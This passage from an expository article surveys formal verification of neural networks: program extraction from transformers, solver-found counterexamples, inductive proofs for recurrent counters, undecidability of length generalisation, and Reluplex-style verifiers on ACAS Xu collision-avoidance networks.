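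This procedure yields a soft model with blended choices, a hard model with one option per choice, and the extracted program. Lee and colleagues scored each separately, because a good soft model doesn't guarantee a good program. One of their networks learned to add one- or two-digit numbers. After 71 passes through the data, the soft model got 90.50% of sums right, but the program extracted from the same saved weights got 14.16% right. The program's score excluded some filler positions that the soft model's score included, so stricter scoring can't explain the drop.

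Further training didn't recover the lost accuracy either, and accuracy was 56.12% after the full 500 passes. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a newer design based on Transformer Programs, where networks learned their task before their choices had become fully discrete. At that stage, a high score may depend on blends of choices that no extracted program can reproduce.

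### Seven copies of the symbol 4

The histogram program that Lee and colleagues examined most closely got every answer right on its sampled test set. They then looked for errors outside the sample using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

Each query covers one input length. For lists of seven symbols, the query has seven unknowns, each of which can be any of the six symbols. Constraints built from the hard model's weights describe how these unknowns determine which positions each head selects, what each lookup table returns and what score each answer gets. The solver then searches for an input on which the network's answer differs from the true count at some position. If it finds one, that input is a candidate counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network is right on every input of that length, provided the constraints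 describe the network correctly.

Lee and colleagues replayed every candidate counterexample because of that proviso. The constraints are a second description of the network, so an error in the translation could produce a false counterexample. They ran each candidate through the extracted Python code and accepted it only if the program gave a wrong answer. Otherwise, they excluded that input and searched again, up to twenty times. Replay can't detect an error that makes the search find no counterexample when one exists, because then there is no input to run.

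For the histogram program, the search led to a list of seven 4s. The program returned six at every position, but the correct answer is seven.

The code shows why. At each position that holds a 4, a numerical head selects every position that holds a 4 and adds 1 for each, which correctly gives seven. The program then picks the highest-scoring column in the file of classifier weights, but that file has columns only for the answers one to six, so the program cannot output seven.

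The list of possible answers came from the training data, which contained no example with a count of seven. Such a gap is likely to arise by chance, because only six of the 335,922 possible inputs consist of seven identical symbols. A training set of 16,000 different inputs drawn uniformly at random would contain none of those six about three times in four.

The counterexample was a single wrong answer, but reading the code showed that the program has no way to answer seven, so it must also fail on the other five lists of seven identical symbols. It also suggested a remedy, adding examples with larger counts to the training data.

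### Running all the inputs

Lee and colleagues then took another histogram network of the same size, trained from a different random starting point, and ran its hard model on every input in the domain. The hard model was wrong on 42 inputs. A random test of 2,000 inputs would have missed all 42 about 78% of the time.

The missing label accounts for only six of the 42 errors, which were all six lists with a count of seven. In the other 36, some symbol appears six times, and six was among the available answers. There are 216 such lists, 36 for each symbol, so the network may have failed on one particular symbol. Lee and colleagues don't report the cause. Without the exhaustive run, it would have been easy to conclude that the missing label explained all the errors.

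For retraining, they constructed 45% of the examples to contain large counts, most of them with identical symbols throughout. They trained five networks from scratch on this mix, and the hard model of each network gave the correct answer on all 335,922 inputs. Because the domain is finite, this exhaustive check is a proof by cases, but it applies to the hard models rather than the Python programs.

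Lee and colleagues traced one retrained program by hand on the list of seven 4s and found that it reached the right answer in a complicated way. Its count of seven alone favours the answer six. The program also adds up the counts at all seven positions, which gives 49, and the weights on this sum change the answer to seven.

The same remedy increased the number of sorting errors. Five sorting networks each failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Retraining them with extra examples of repeated symbols corrected their errors on the longest lists of identical symbols, the kind of input that had motivated the change, but each network then failed on between 33 and 76 inputs. The retrained networks would still have passed a test on the known counterexamples alone. Lee and colleagues obtained one sorting network with no errors after about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures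 of training data.

Running every input was also faster than using the solver in the hardest case the researchers report, a task called double histogram. For each position in a list, the program must output how many different symbols occur as often as the symbol at that position. The solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors for lists of six symbols, and it hadn't finished after eight hours for lists of seven. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven and found no errors.

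### Single errors explained, an algorithm still unknown

Histogram programs were nearly right to begin with, but frequency ranking went much worse. In frequency ranking, the network lists each different symbol once, from most to least frequent, with ties listed in order of first appearance in the input.

Researchers usually score such tasks by token accuracy, the share of output positions that are right. The best baseline network reached 82.89% token accuracy on ranking, but it got every position right in only 16.45% of its answers. For addition, the two figures were 75.12% and 2.73%. Friedman and colleagues, who tested ranking, and Oosterlaar and colleagues, who introduced the addition task, had both scored their networks by token accuracy, so readers could not tell from their results how often a whole answer was right.

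Lee and colleagues traced one error on the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4]. The correct ranking is [4, 3, 1], but the program returned [4, 4, 1]. One of its heads had correctly counted four 4s. But the classifier weights for that count lowered the score of 3, the correct answer for the second position, much more than the score of 4, so the program put 4 there instead.

They then retrained with a larger network, more data and many more ties. The new program returned [4, 1, 1] for the same input. This time a head had correctly counted two 3s, but the weights for that count lowered the score of 3 and raised the score of 1.

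| Score at the second position | Baseline: 3 (correct) | Baseline: 4 (returned) | Retrained: 3 (correct) | Retrained: 1 (returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From everything except the count | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| From the correct count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

These sums explain why each program gave the answer it did on this input. They don't show what removing the counting head would do, because later components can also use the count. They also don't reveal a general method for ranking. Each program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm of either.

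Others have had the same difficulty. Oosterlaar and colleagues tried to follow the programs they had extracted but gave up on drawing firm conclusions, which they blamed partly on their own inexperience. Friedman and colleagues found that a sorting program of about 300 lines relied on various rules of thumb. For example, one head searches for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling most later ones. A printed program is complete and exact, but a person may still be unable to say what it does in general.

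The solver can search for errors without anyone understanding the program, but it needs the right specification. For frequency ranking, the query required the answer to contain every distinct symbol, with counts that never increase from one entry to the next. Any violation of these conditions is a real error, and the solver found several, the shortest on a list of two symbols. However, the query didn't specify the order of tied symbols, so a program could have put every tie in the wrong order and still passed.

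### Longer inputs

The exhaustive runs did not test lists of more than seven symbols. The retrained histogram program that Lee and colleagues traced has answer labels only from one to seven, so it could not give the right answer when a symbol appears eight times. Oosterlaar and colleagues tested Transformer Programs on inputs up to ten symbols longer than any in training. Accuracy on the histogram task hardly fell, but the programs did not get a perfect score on any task.

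Ordinary transformers sometimes do learn rules that work at greater lengths, and researchers have begun to extract programs from them too. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method that rewrites a small transformer as a very large program, then removes the parts that have little effect. The method often succeeded with networks that handled longer inputs than they had seen in training, and failed with those that didn't. For example, it reduced a network that finds the most frequent symbol to a two-step program that measures how common each symbol is and picks the highest value. But the short programs presented in the paper keep only somewhat more than 90% of the original networks' performance, so a proof about one of these programs would not be a proof about the network it came from.

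Proofs for every length are possible if one starts from the program. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small language for rules that transformers can express by counting. Their system searches for a short program that fits a set of examples, then uses an automatic checker to compare it with a reference program on inputs of any length. If the two differ, the checker returns a counterexample, which joins the examples for the next round. For correctly nested brackets, this took 21 rounds and a little over a minute, but on several other tasks the system ran out of time. No procedure can settle every such question, because verification is undecidable for both C-RASP and transformers. The programs come from a direct search, so the proofs don't apply to a network that someone has trained on the same task.

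## Recurrent networks and inputs of any length

Lee and colleagues could run their histogram networks on every input because they had capped the lists at seven symbols. Without a cap there are infinitely many inputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. Recurrent networks take inputs of any length by applying the same update at every step, and this repetition can make it possible to prove something about all lengths.

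A recurrent network starts from a fixed state h₀ and, on reading the t-th symbol xₜ, computes a new state

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

When the sequence ends, a second function turns the last state into an answer, such as accept or reject. Because g is the same at every step, one can prove something about every sequence by induction, using a property of the state that holds at the start and that each step preserves. The hard part is finding this property, since a trained network's state may consist of hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning.

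### Email addresses without an @

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network to recognise simple email addresses made of letters, digits, full stops and the @ sign. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps, adds and passes on. The trained network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it wrongly accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Finding each of these took less than four seconds.

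The researchers found them by comparing the network with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state for each state and symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an @ needs only two states, "not yet" and "seen". Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* builds an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a string on which it fails.

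A trained network can easily serve as the teacher for questions about single strings, because answering them only requires running the network. Deciding whether the network and an automaton agree on all strings is much harder, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer. They divided the network's possible states into regions, treated each region as one state of a second automaton, and stepped through the two automata in parallel.

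Suppose two strings lead the network into the same region but lead the proposed automaton to two different states. L\* never proposes an automaton with redundant states, so some continuation must produce different outputs from those two states. Adding this continuation to both strings gives two longer strings for which the automaton's outputs differ but the regions' outputs match. The program then runs the network on both strings. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on either string, L\* receives that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse and the program splits it.

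Every disagreement found this way is real, because it is based on the network's own output. But the mistake may be the automaton's rather than the network's. For example, the search also produced 9s.not and 0ch.nom, which the network correctly rejected. A random search with the same 400-second limit found no disagreements except an example the researchers had supplied.

The search found mistakes but did not explain them. After 178 seconds, L\* had produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was barely better than chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent.

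The method often did much better with simpler languages. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the language that the network was supposed to learn. The method is good at finding counterexamples, but even with these languages it does not certify its result, because agreement between the automaton and the regions does not prove that the network agrees with either. In one experiment, the program stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

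Much larger test sets have missed errors too. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 system by Gorman and Sproat for normalising written numbers, which made no errors on 22 million training samples or 2.2 million validation samples but made occasional errors on 240,000 new ones. By the 3/N rule, a network that makes no errors on 2.2 million random tests should average at most about a third of an error per 240,000 samples. Either the new samples came from a different distribution, or the validation samples had helped to select the network and were no longer an independent test.

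### A counter that works for every n

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings with n copies of a followed by n copies of b, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton recognises it, because an automaton with a fixed number of states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's, and it then accepts the same strings of b's after both. A network that is correct for every n therefore has to count the a's.

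Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such a network by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The network reads a string that begins with a marker and predicts each next symbol. While it reads a's, the next symbol could be either letter. From the first b onwards, the only right prediction is another b until the numbers of a's and b's match, and then the end marker.

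A single unit does the counting, and three numbers determine its behaviour. The weight from the input that signals an a is 2, the bias is −1, and a connection of weight 1 feeds the unit's previous value back into it. Its value c therefore changes at each step by the rule

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + 2·[xₜ = a] − 1,

where the bracket is 1 if the symbol is an a and 0 otherwise. The start marker is not an a, so it takes the counter from 0 to −1.

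The counter starts at −1, and each a adds 2 − 1 = 1, so by induction it equals n − 1 after n copies of a. Each b that follows subtracts 1, because only the bias then acts, so after j copies of b the counter equals n − 1 − j.

| Read so far | Value of the counter | Right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| k copies of a (k ≥ 1) | k − 1 | a or b |
| n copies of a, j of b, with 1 ≤ j < n | n − 1 − j, which is 0 or more | b |
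| n copies of a, n of b | −1 | end marker |

During the b's, the counter stays at 0 or above until the last b brings it to −1. Output units that switch from predicting "b" to predicting "end" when the counter drops from 0 to −1 are therefore right for every n. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* completes the proof by tracing every unit of the network through such a string, including the units that produce the probabilities.

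The paper also proves by induction that another of its networks adds binary numbers. Input-output certificates for addition, by contrast, cover a single input size and can grow exponentially with that size. Similar inductive arguments can also certify networks on graphs and mazes of any size.

### A perfect LSTM, built by hand

LSTMs trained by gradient descent tend to count less accurately than hand-built ones. To investigate why, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*) built a perfect LSTM and compared it with trained ones of the same size.

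An LSTM updates each memory cell by the formula c′ = f·c + i·g. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the new content g lies between −1 and 1. An output gate then decides how much of each cell the next layer can read. The hand-built LSTM has three cells:

- Biases of 127 hold every forget gate and input gate at 1, so no cell loses anything and all new content is added in full.
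- In the third cell, a weight of 127 for an a and −127 for a b makes the new content +1 or −1. The cell therefore holds the number of a's minus the number of b's.
- The first two cells store a constant 1 when the start marker arrives.
- The output gates have biases of −127 and a weight of 254 on one symbol each. The start marker opens only the first gate, an a only the second and a b only the third.

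After a b, the next layer uses only the count. If the count is positive, the layer predicts another b. If the count is 0, only the layer's biases act, and they favour the end marker. The network was right on every string up to n = 1,500, and Lan and colleagues state that it is correct for any n.

The proof of that statement for every n assumes an idealised arithmetic, in which gates are exactly 1 and whole numbers can be of any size. Neither exact arithmetic nor float32, the 32-bit rounded arithmetic in which many networks run, meets both conditions. In exact arithmetic a gate never quite reaches 1. With an input of 127 it falls short by about 7 parts in 10⁵⁶, and the resulting leak would spoil the count at around n = 10²⁷. In float32 the gate rounds to exactly 1, which removes the leak, but float32 cannot represent 16,777,217, so a counter that reaches 16,777,216 stays there however many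 a's follow.

### Why training doesn't find it

For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs under 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the network with the lowest validation loss. The training strings went up to n = 21, and the validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71. The chosen network was right on every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory cells acted as an inexact counter. LSTMs that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained on the same language in a 2018 paper failed from n = 256.

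The perfect, hand-built LSTM and the trained LSTM both had a loss of 0.358 on the training strings, to three digits, so the fit to the data gave no reason to prefer the hand-built one. An LSTM trained without early stopping reached a slightly lower loss, 0.357, by overfitting. Developers usually counter overfitting with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, each multiplied by a chosen coefficient.

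Both penalties greatly increase the hand-built LSTM's loss. Its 16 large weights add up to 2,413, so even the smallest L1 coefficient the researchers tried, 0.1, adds about 241. The total loss near the trained LSTM was as low as 16.7. The choice of 127 only partly explains the difference. Inputs of 18 are enough to make the gates round to 1 in float32, but using 18 in place of 127 would still give a loss of about 44.

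Lan and colleagues also searched around the hand-built LSTM for weights with a lower loss. Under L2, and under L1 with larger coefficients, the lowest-loss networks they found nearby made mistakes. They searched only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights, so another perfect network that L1 or L2 would favour could still exist, though they consider this unlikely.

Their alternative is the minimum description length principle, which the 2022 search had also used. It minimises

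|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data with the network's predictions. Each weight is written as a fraction, so 2/5 costs 13 bits. A weight such as 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, costs more than 0.1 although it is smaller. By this measure the hand-built LSTM scored 3,920, and nothing near the trained one scored below 5,880. In the slice that the researchers searched, the perfect network was the minimum.

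In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages. For each language, they started with a recurrent network that predicted the right probabilities, added it to a population of random networks, and used an evolutionary search to improve the population under one of four objectives. The table gives the percentage by which the winning network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum.

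| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Nested brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Description length gave the best result overall, but it did not always keep a perfect network. For the fragment of English, the search cut the perfect network from 870 bits to 414. The smaller network fit the training data equally well, so it scored better, but it gave probability zero to at least one correct next word in the test set.

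In a separate experiment, Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from perfect networks for three of the languages. The networks drifted away from these solutions with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, and their test losses rose, though by less than half a percent for aⁿbⁿ. Description length could not be tried with gradient descent because it changes in jumps. The evolutionary runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours each, on networks far smaller than those in ordinary use.

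A rise of half a percent would be harmless for many purposes, but an induction fails if a single step loses any of the count, since the error can build up with every further symbol. A counter that is slightly off therefore cannot be proved correct for every n.

### Whether testing can ever stop

The trained LSTM failed at n = 73, two more than the value of n for its longest validation string. One might hope to calculate in advance a length such that any network that is correct on all strings up to that length is also correct on all longer ones.

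Two finite automata with m and k states compute the same function if they agree on every string shorter than m × k. When they run side by side, there are m × k possible pairs of states. If the automata differ, they cannot visit the same pair twice while reading the shortest string on which they differ, because cutting out the part between the two visits would give a shorter one. That string is therefore shorter than m × k. A network that runs in float32 is also a finite automaton, but a huge one. The state of an LSTM with three cells consists of six 32-bit numbers, which allows up to 2¹⁹² states, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

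Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked the same question about C-RASP, the counting language for which Jiang and colleagues had built their checker. A C-RASP program accepts or rejects a string by comparing how often various conditions have held so far. Such a program can, for example, express the nesting rule for brackets. The researchers define the *length complexity* of C-RASP, for each program size c, as the smallest length n such that any two programs of size up to c that differ on some string also differ on one of length at most n.

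A computable limit on this length exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Given the limit, an algorithm can decide equivalence by running both programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can compute the limit for programs up to size c by taking all pairs of these programs, discarding the equivalent ones, and running each remaining pair on longer and longer strings until the two programs differ. The limit is the length of the longest string needed.

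Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Any such equation can be broken into equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z, so it is enough to express these forms as conditions on strings, where each variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs.

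Addition is easy, because a program can directly check that the x's and y's together equal the z's. Multiplication needs a pattern. The string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and so represents 2 × 3 = 6. Apart from the order of the letters, the program has to check two things. At every y, the small z's so far must outnumber the capital Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y the two must be equal. These conditions force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the total number of z's is the product.

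The full program checks one such string for each small equation, with separators between them, and requires each variable to have the same count in every string. It accepts some input if and only if the original equation has a solution. An algorithm that determines whether a C-RASP program is equivalent to one that rejects everything would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

The shortest string that a program accepts can be extremely long, even when the program encodes an equation that mathematicians can solve. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. A short program can encode this equation and reject every string of fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters. A tester who tried only shorter strings could reasonably conclude that it rejects everything. In the worst case, the length of the shortest accepted string grows faster than any computable function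 of program size.

C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as a class of idealised transformers, with matching depth. These transformers round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the precision grows with the length of the input. The result therefore holds for them too, even with only two layers. In 2025, Chen, Ma and Li had already found a computable limit for single-layer programs and for some two-layer programs. Their two-layer finding is compatible with the new result because, as Yang and colleagues show, those programs cannot use constants (such as the four in "at most four more a's than b's") and so cannot recognise brackets with limited nesting.

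Because the result rests on equivalence, it limits checks of the parameters as much as it limits tests. If a verifier could always decide correctly from the weights whether any two such transformers agree on every string, one could compute a limit on the length of the strings that need testing, and no such limit is computable. A sound verifier for this class must therefore leave some questions undecided, however long it runs. The difficulty lies in confirming that a network is correct, because a search through longer and longer strings eventually finds any counterexample that exists. Proofs for particular networks are still possible, such as the induction for the counter.

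### Limits for rounded arithmetic

Real transformers also round inside attention. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough, so the head can count only up to some threshold. For transformers that round in this way, Yang and colleagues found a computable limit on the length, exponential in the transformer's size and precision.

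They also showed that the limit cannot be much smaller in general. A transformer with one layer and p bits of precision can recognise the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 letters. With a two-letter alphabet, the number of strings of 65,536 letters has 19,729 digits, so nobody could complete a proof by testing them all.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, gave limits on the length of string that needs testing, based on a transformer's layers, width, alphabet and arithmetic. Such a transformer never removes the results it has stored for a position, so they could describe the difference between two transformers as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If this automaton can change state at most C times, two transformers that agree on every string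 up to length C agree on all strings. They proved that any such limit must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, which is about 4 billion for 32-bit numbers.

Since nobody can run all strings up to length C, they also calculated how many random strings a learner needs, a number that depends strongly on the strings' length. In the analysis, each letter of a random string moves the automaton forward with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the size of the alphabet. The number of training strings required is inversely proportional to the probability of at least C forward moves. With s = 2 and C = 20, strings of 20 letters produce at least 20 forward moves about once in a million times, strings of 21 letters about 11 times as often, and strings of 40 letters more than half the time. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 letters therefore cuts the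 required number of strings by a factor of about 590,000.

To test this, the researchers trained ordinary transformers in float32 on three families of tasks, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. They kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy and tested these on strings up to five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed, roughly as predicted. More complex tasks needed more and longer training strings. Network size mattered less than the theory allows for.

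The theory makes several assumptions that ordinary training does not meet. The transformers have no positional encodings, which most real transformers use to represent where each symbol is in the input. The learner either picks any weights that fit all the training data or draws random weights until it finds some that fit. The target must be a function the architecture can represent exactly. Henry and colleagues say their constants are too large to give realistic numbers for particular tasks and models.

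Their guarantee for random training strings also covers only the error rate on longer random strings. A failure on a⁷³b⁷³ would barely change that rate, because it is one of about 10⁴⁴ strings of its length over two letters.

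## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and automated proofs

Given enough time, a program can always decide whether a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs satisfies a property made up of linear inequalities, whereas some questions about correctness are undecidable for transformers that read strings of any length. This is possible because the ReLUs divide the range of real-valued inputs into finitely many pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Researchers have tested many programs that do this on the same set of networks, which tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

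### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system. Its developers calculated the best advice for a large number of situations in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks that imitate the table and need less than 3 megabytes. The aircraft networks that Jia and Rinard checked had the same purpose.

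Each of the 45 networks has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second.

The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (COC), which means no turn is needed, and for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns (WL, WR, SL and SR). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters.

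Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because a fault could lie between the tested inputs, and wrote down ten properties to prove. Under the third, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft:

One safety property for a collision-avoidance network covers an intruder that is almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and its heading relative to the aircraft's is at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster. For every input in this range, the network should score "clear of conflict" higher than at least one of the four turn advisories (weak left, weak right,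 strong left and strong right). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so a network with this property never advises "clear of conflict" in these conditions.

The fifth requires a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left:

One safety property for a collision-avoidance network covers an intruder that is close and approaching from the left. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left of the aircraft's heading, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with a relative heading between −π and −π + 0.005 radians. The aircraft's speed is 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder's is 0 to 400. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so the property requires that, for every input in these ranges, "strong right" score strictly lower than "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right" and "strong left".

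The Reluplex verifier proved the third property for all 42 networks to which that property applied, taking a total of just under eight hours. Checking the fifth property, which applied to only one network, took more than five hours.

### Two states for every ReLU

Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It combines the precondition, the network's equations and the negation of the postcondition into one set of constraints, and the property holds if no numbers satisfy them all. Apart from the ReLUs, these constraints are linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

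A ReLU with input z and output r is either off, with z ≤ 0 and r = 0, or on, with z ≥ 0 and r = z. Both states are linear, so fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a problem that the simplex method can solve. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore delays fixing the states. It treats z and r as separate variables, temporarily allows values that match neither state, and corrects these violations one at a time.

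Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every variable at 0. It raises the output to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU to output 0.5, which requires that ReLU's input to be 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so the search has found its answer without fixing the state of either ReLU. (The paper describes this network as always returning its input. That is true for the inputs in the query, but for −1 the network returns 1.)

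Proving that no solution exists usually takes some splitting into cases. Take the two-unit maximum network again, with a and b between 0 and 10 and output

s = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b).

The property is that s never exceeds 10, so the verifier searches for a solution with s > 10.

1. Since b is never negative, the first ReLU is on throughout and outputs b.
2. The second ReLU's input, a − b, can be anywhere from −10 to 10, so the verifier splits on it.
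3. If the second ReLU is on, it outputs a − b. Then s = b + (a − b) = a, which is at most 10, so s > 10 is impossible.
4. If it is off, it outputs 0. Then s = b, which is also at most 10, so s > 10 is again impossible.

Neither case has a solution, which proves the property for every a and b in the range.

The first step avoided a split by using a bound on b. Using bounds this way was very effective on the aircraft networks, where fixing about 10% of the ReLUs often led to bounds that settled all the rest. For the third property, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network on average. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler queries, with a four-hour limit per query. None of the five solved more than three queries, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

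### Bounds first, then branches

Reluplex was still slow. Checking the first of the ten properties took more than four and a half days in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. The best current verifiers rely much more on bounds. They quickly calculate bounds for the whole network, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to decide the property.

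Interval analysis could show only that the maximum network's output stays below 20, because it forgets how the two units are related. Linear bound propagation keeps part of that relation by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When z lies between −10 and 10, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 10)/2, the line that joins its two endpoints. Therefore

s ≤ b + (a − b + 10)/2 = (a + b)/2 + 5 ≤ 15.

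The bound has improved from 20 to 15 because half of b cancels, but it is still too loose to prove that s stays at or below 10. The verifier then branches on the second ReLU, and the bound in each branch is exactly 10. In a large network, the verifier can stop working on a branch as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property, without fixing the remaining ReLUs. Graphics processors speed this up greatly.

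Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that methods of this kind again performed best in the field's annual contest. Three of the 13 tools decided all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query. These included every query on which Reluplex had run out of time. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

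The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had mixed results on other networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores or advice are right in a stated region | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within a bound, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings nearly respect the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
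| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 |
| An image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 177 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided every query about it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the time limits averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet-16 and were under two minutes for the transformers, whose designers had also removed the easy queries. But the number of ReLUs matters less than how many of them can switch between active and inactive over the allowed inputs, and a slight change to one image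 may switch few of them. Transformers also contain operations, such as softmax, that don't split into two linear cases as a ReLU does.

### What a list of properties leaves out

Each VGGNet-16 query concerns one image and its close variants. The aircraft properties are broader, but some still cover a very small part of the input range. The third property applies to about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the distances, angles and speeds for which the networks were designed, so a network can satisfy it and still give bad advice on almost all other inputs.

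A property can also be wrong. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The failure of the eighth property exposed a real discrepancy with the table, which simulations had also found. People who knew the system had to distinguish these cases, because Reluplex could not.

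The table fully specifies the advice, but only at its grid points. Always agreeing with the table is also a demanding standard, and Jia and Rinard's larger network did not meet it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a compromise that combines a network, for compression, with a lookup table, for provable correctness.

The networks are meant to match the table so that aircraft avoid collisions, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and calculated which situations one second earlier could lead there under the networks' advice. They repeated this until no earlier situations remained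 or they reached one outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, where an encounter begins. To keep the calculation finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and refined the grid when the proof failed.

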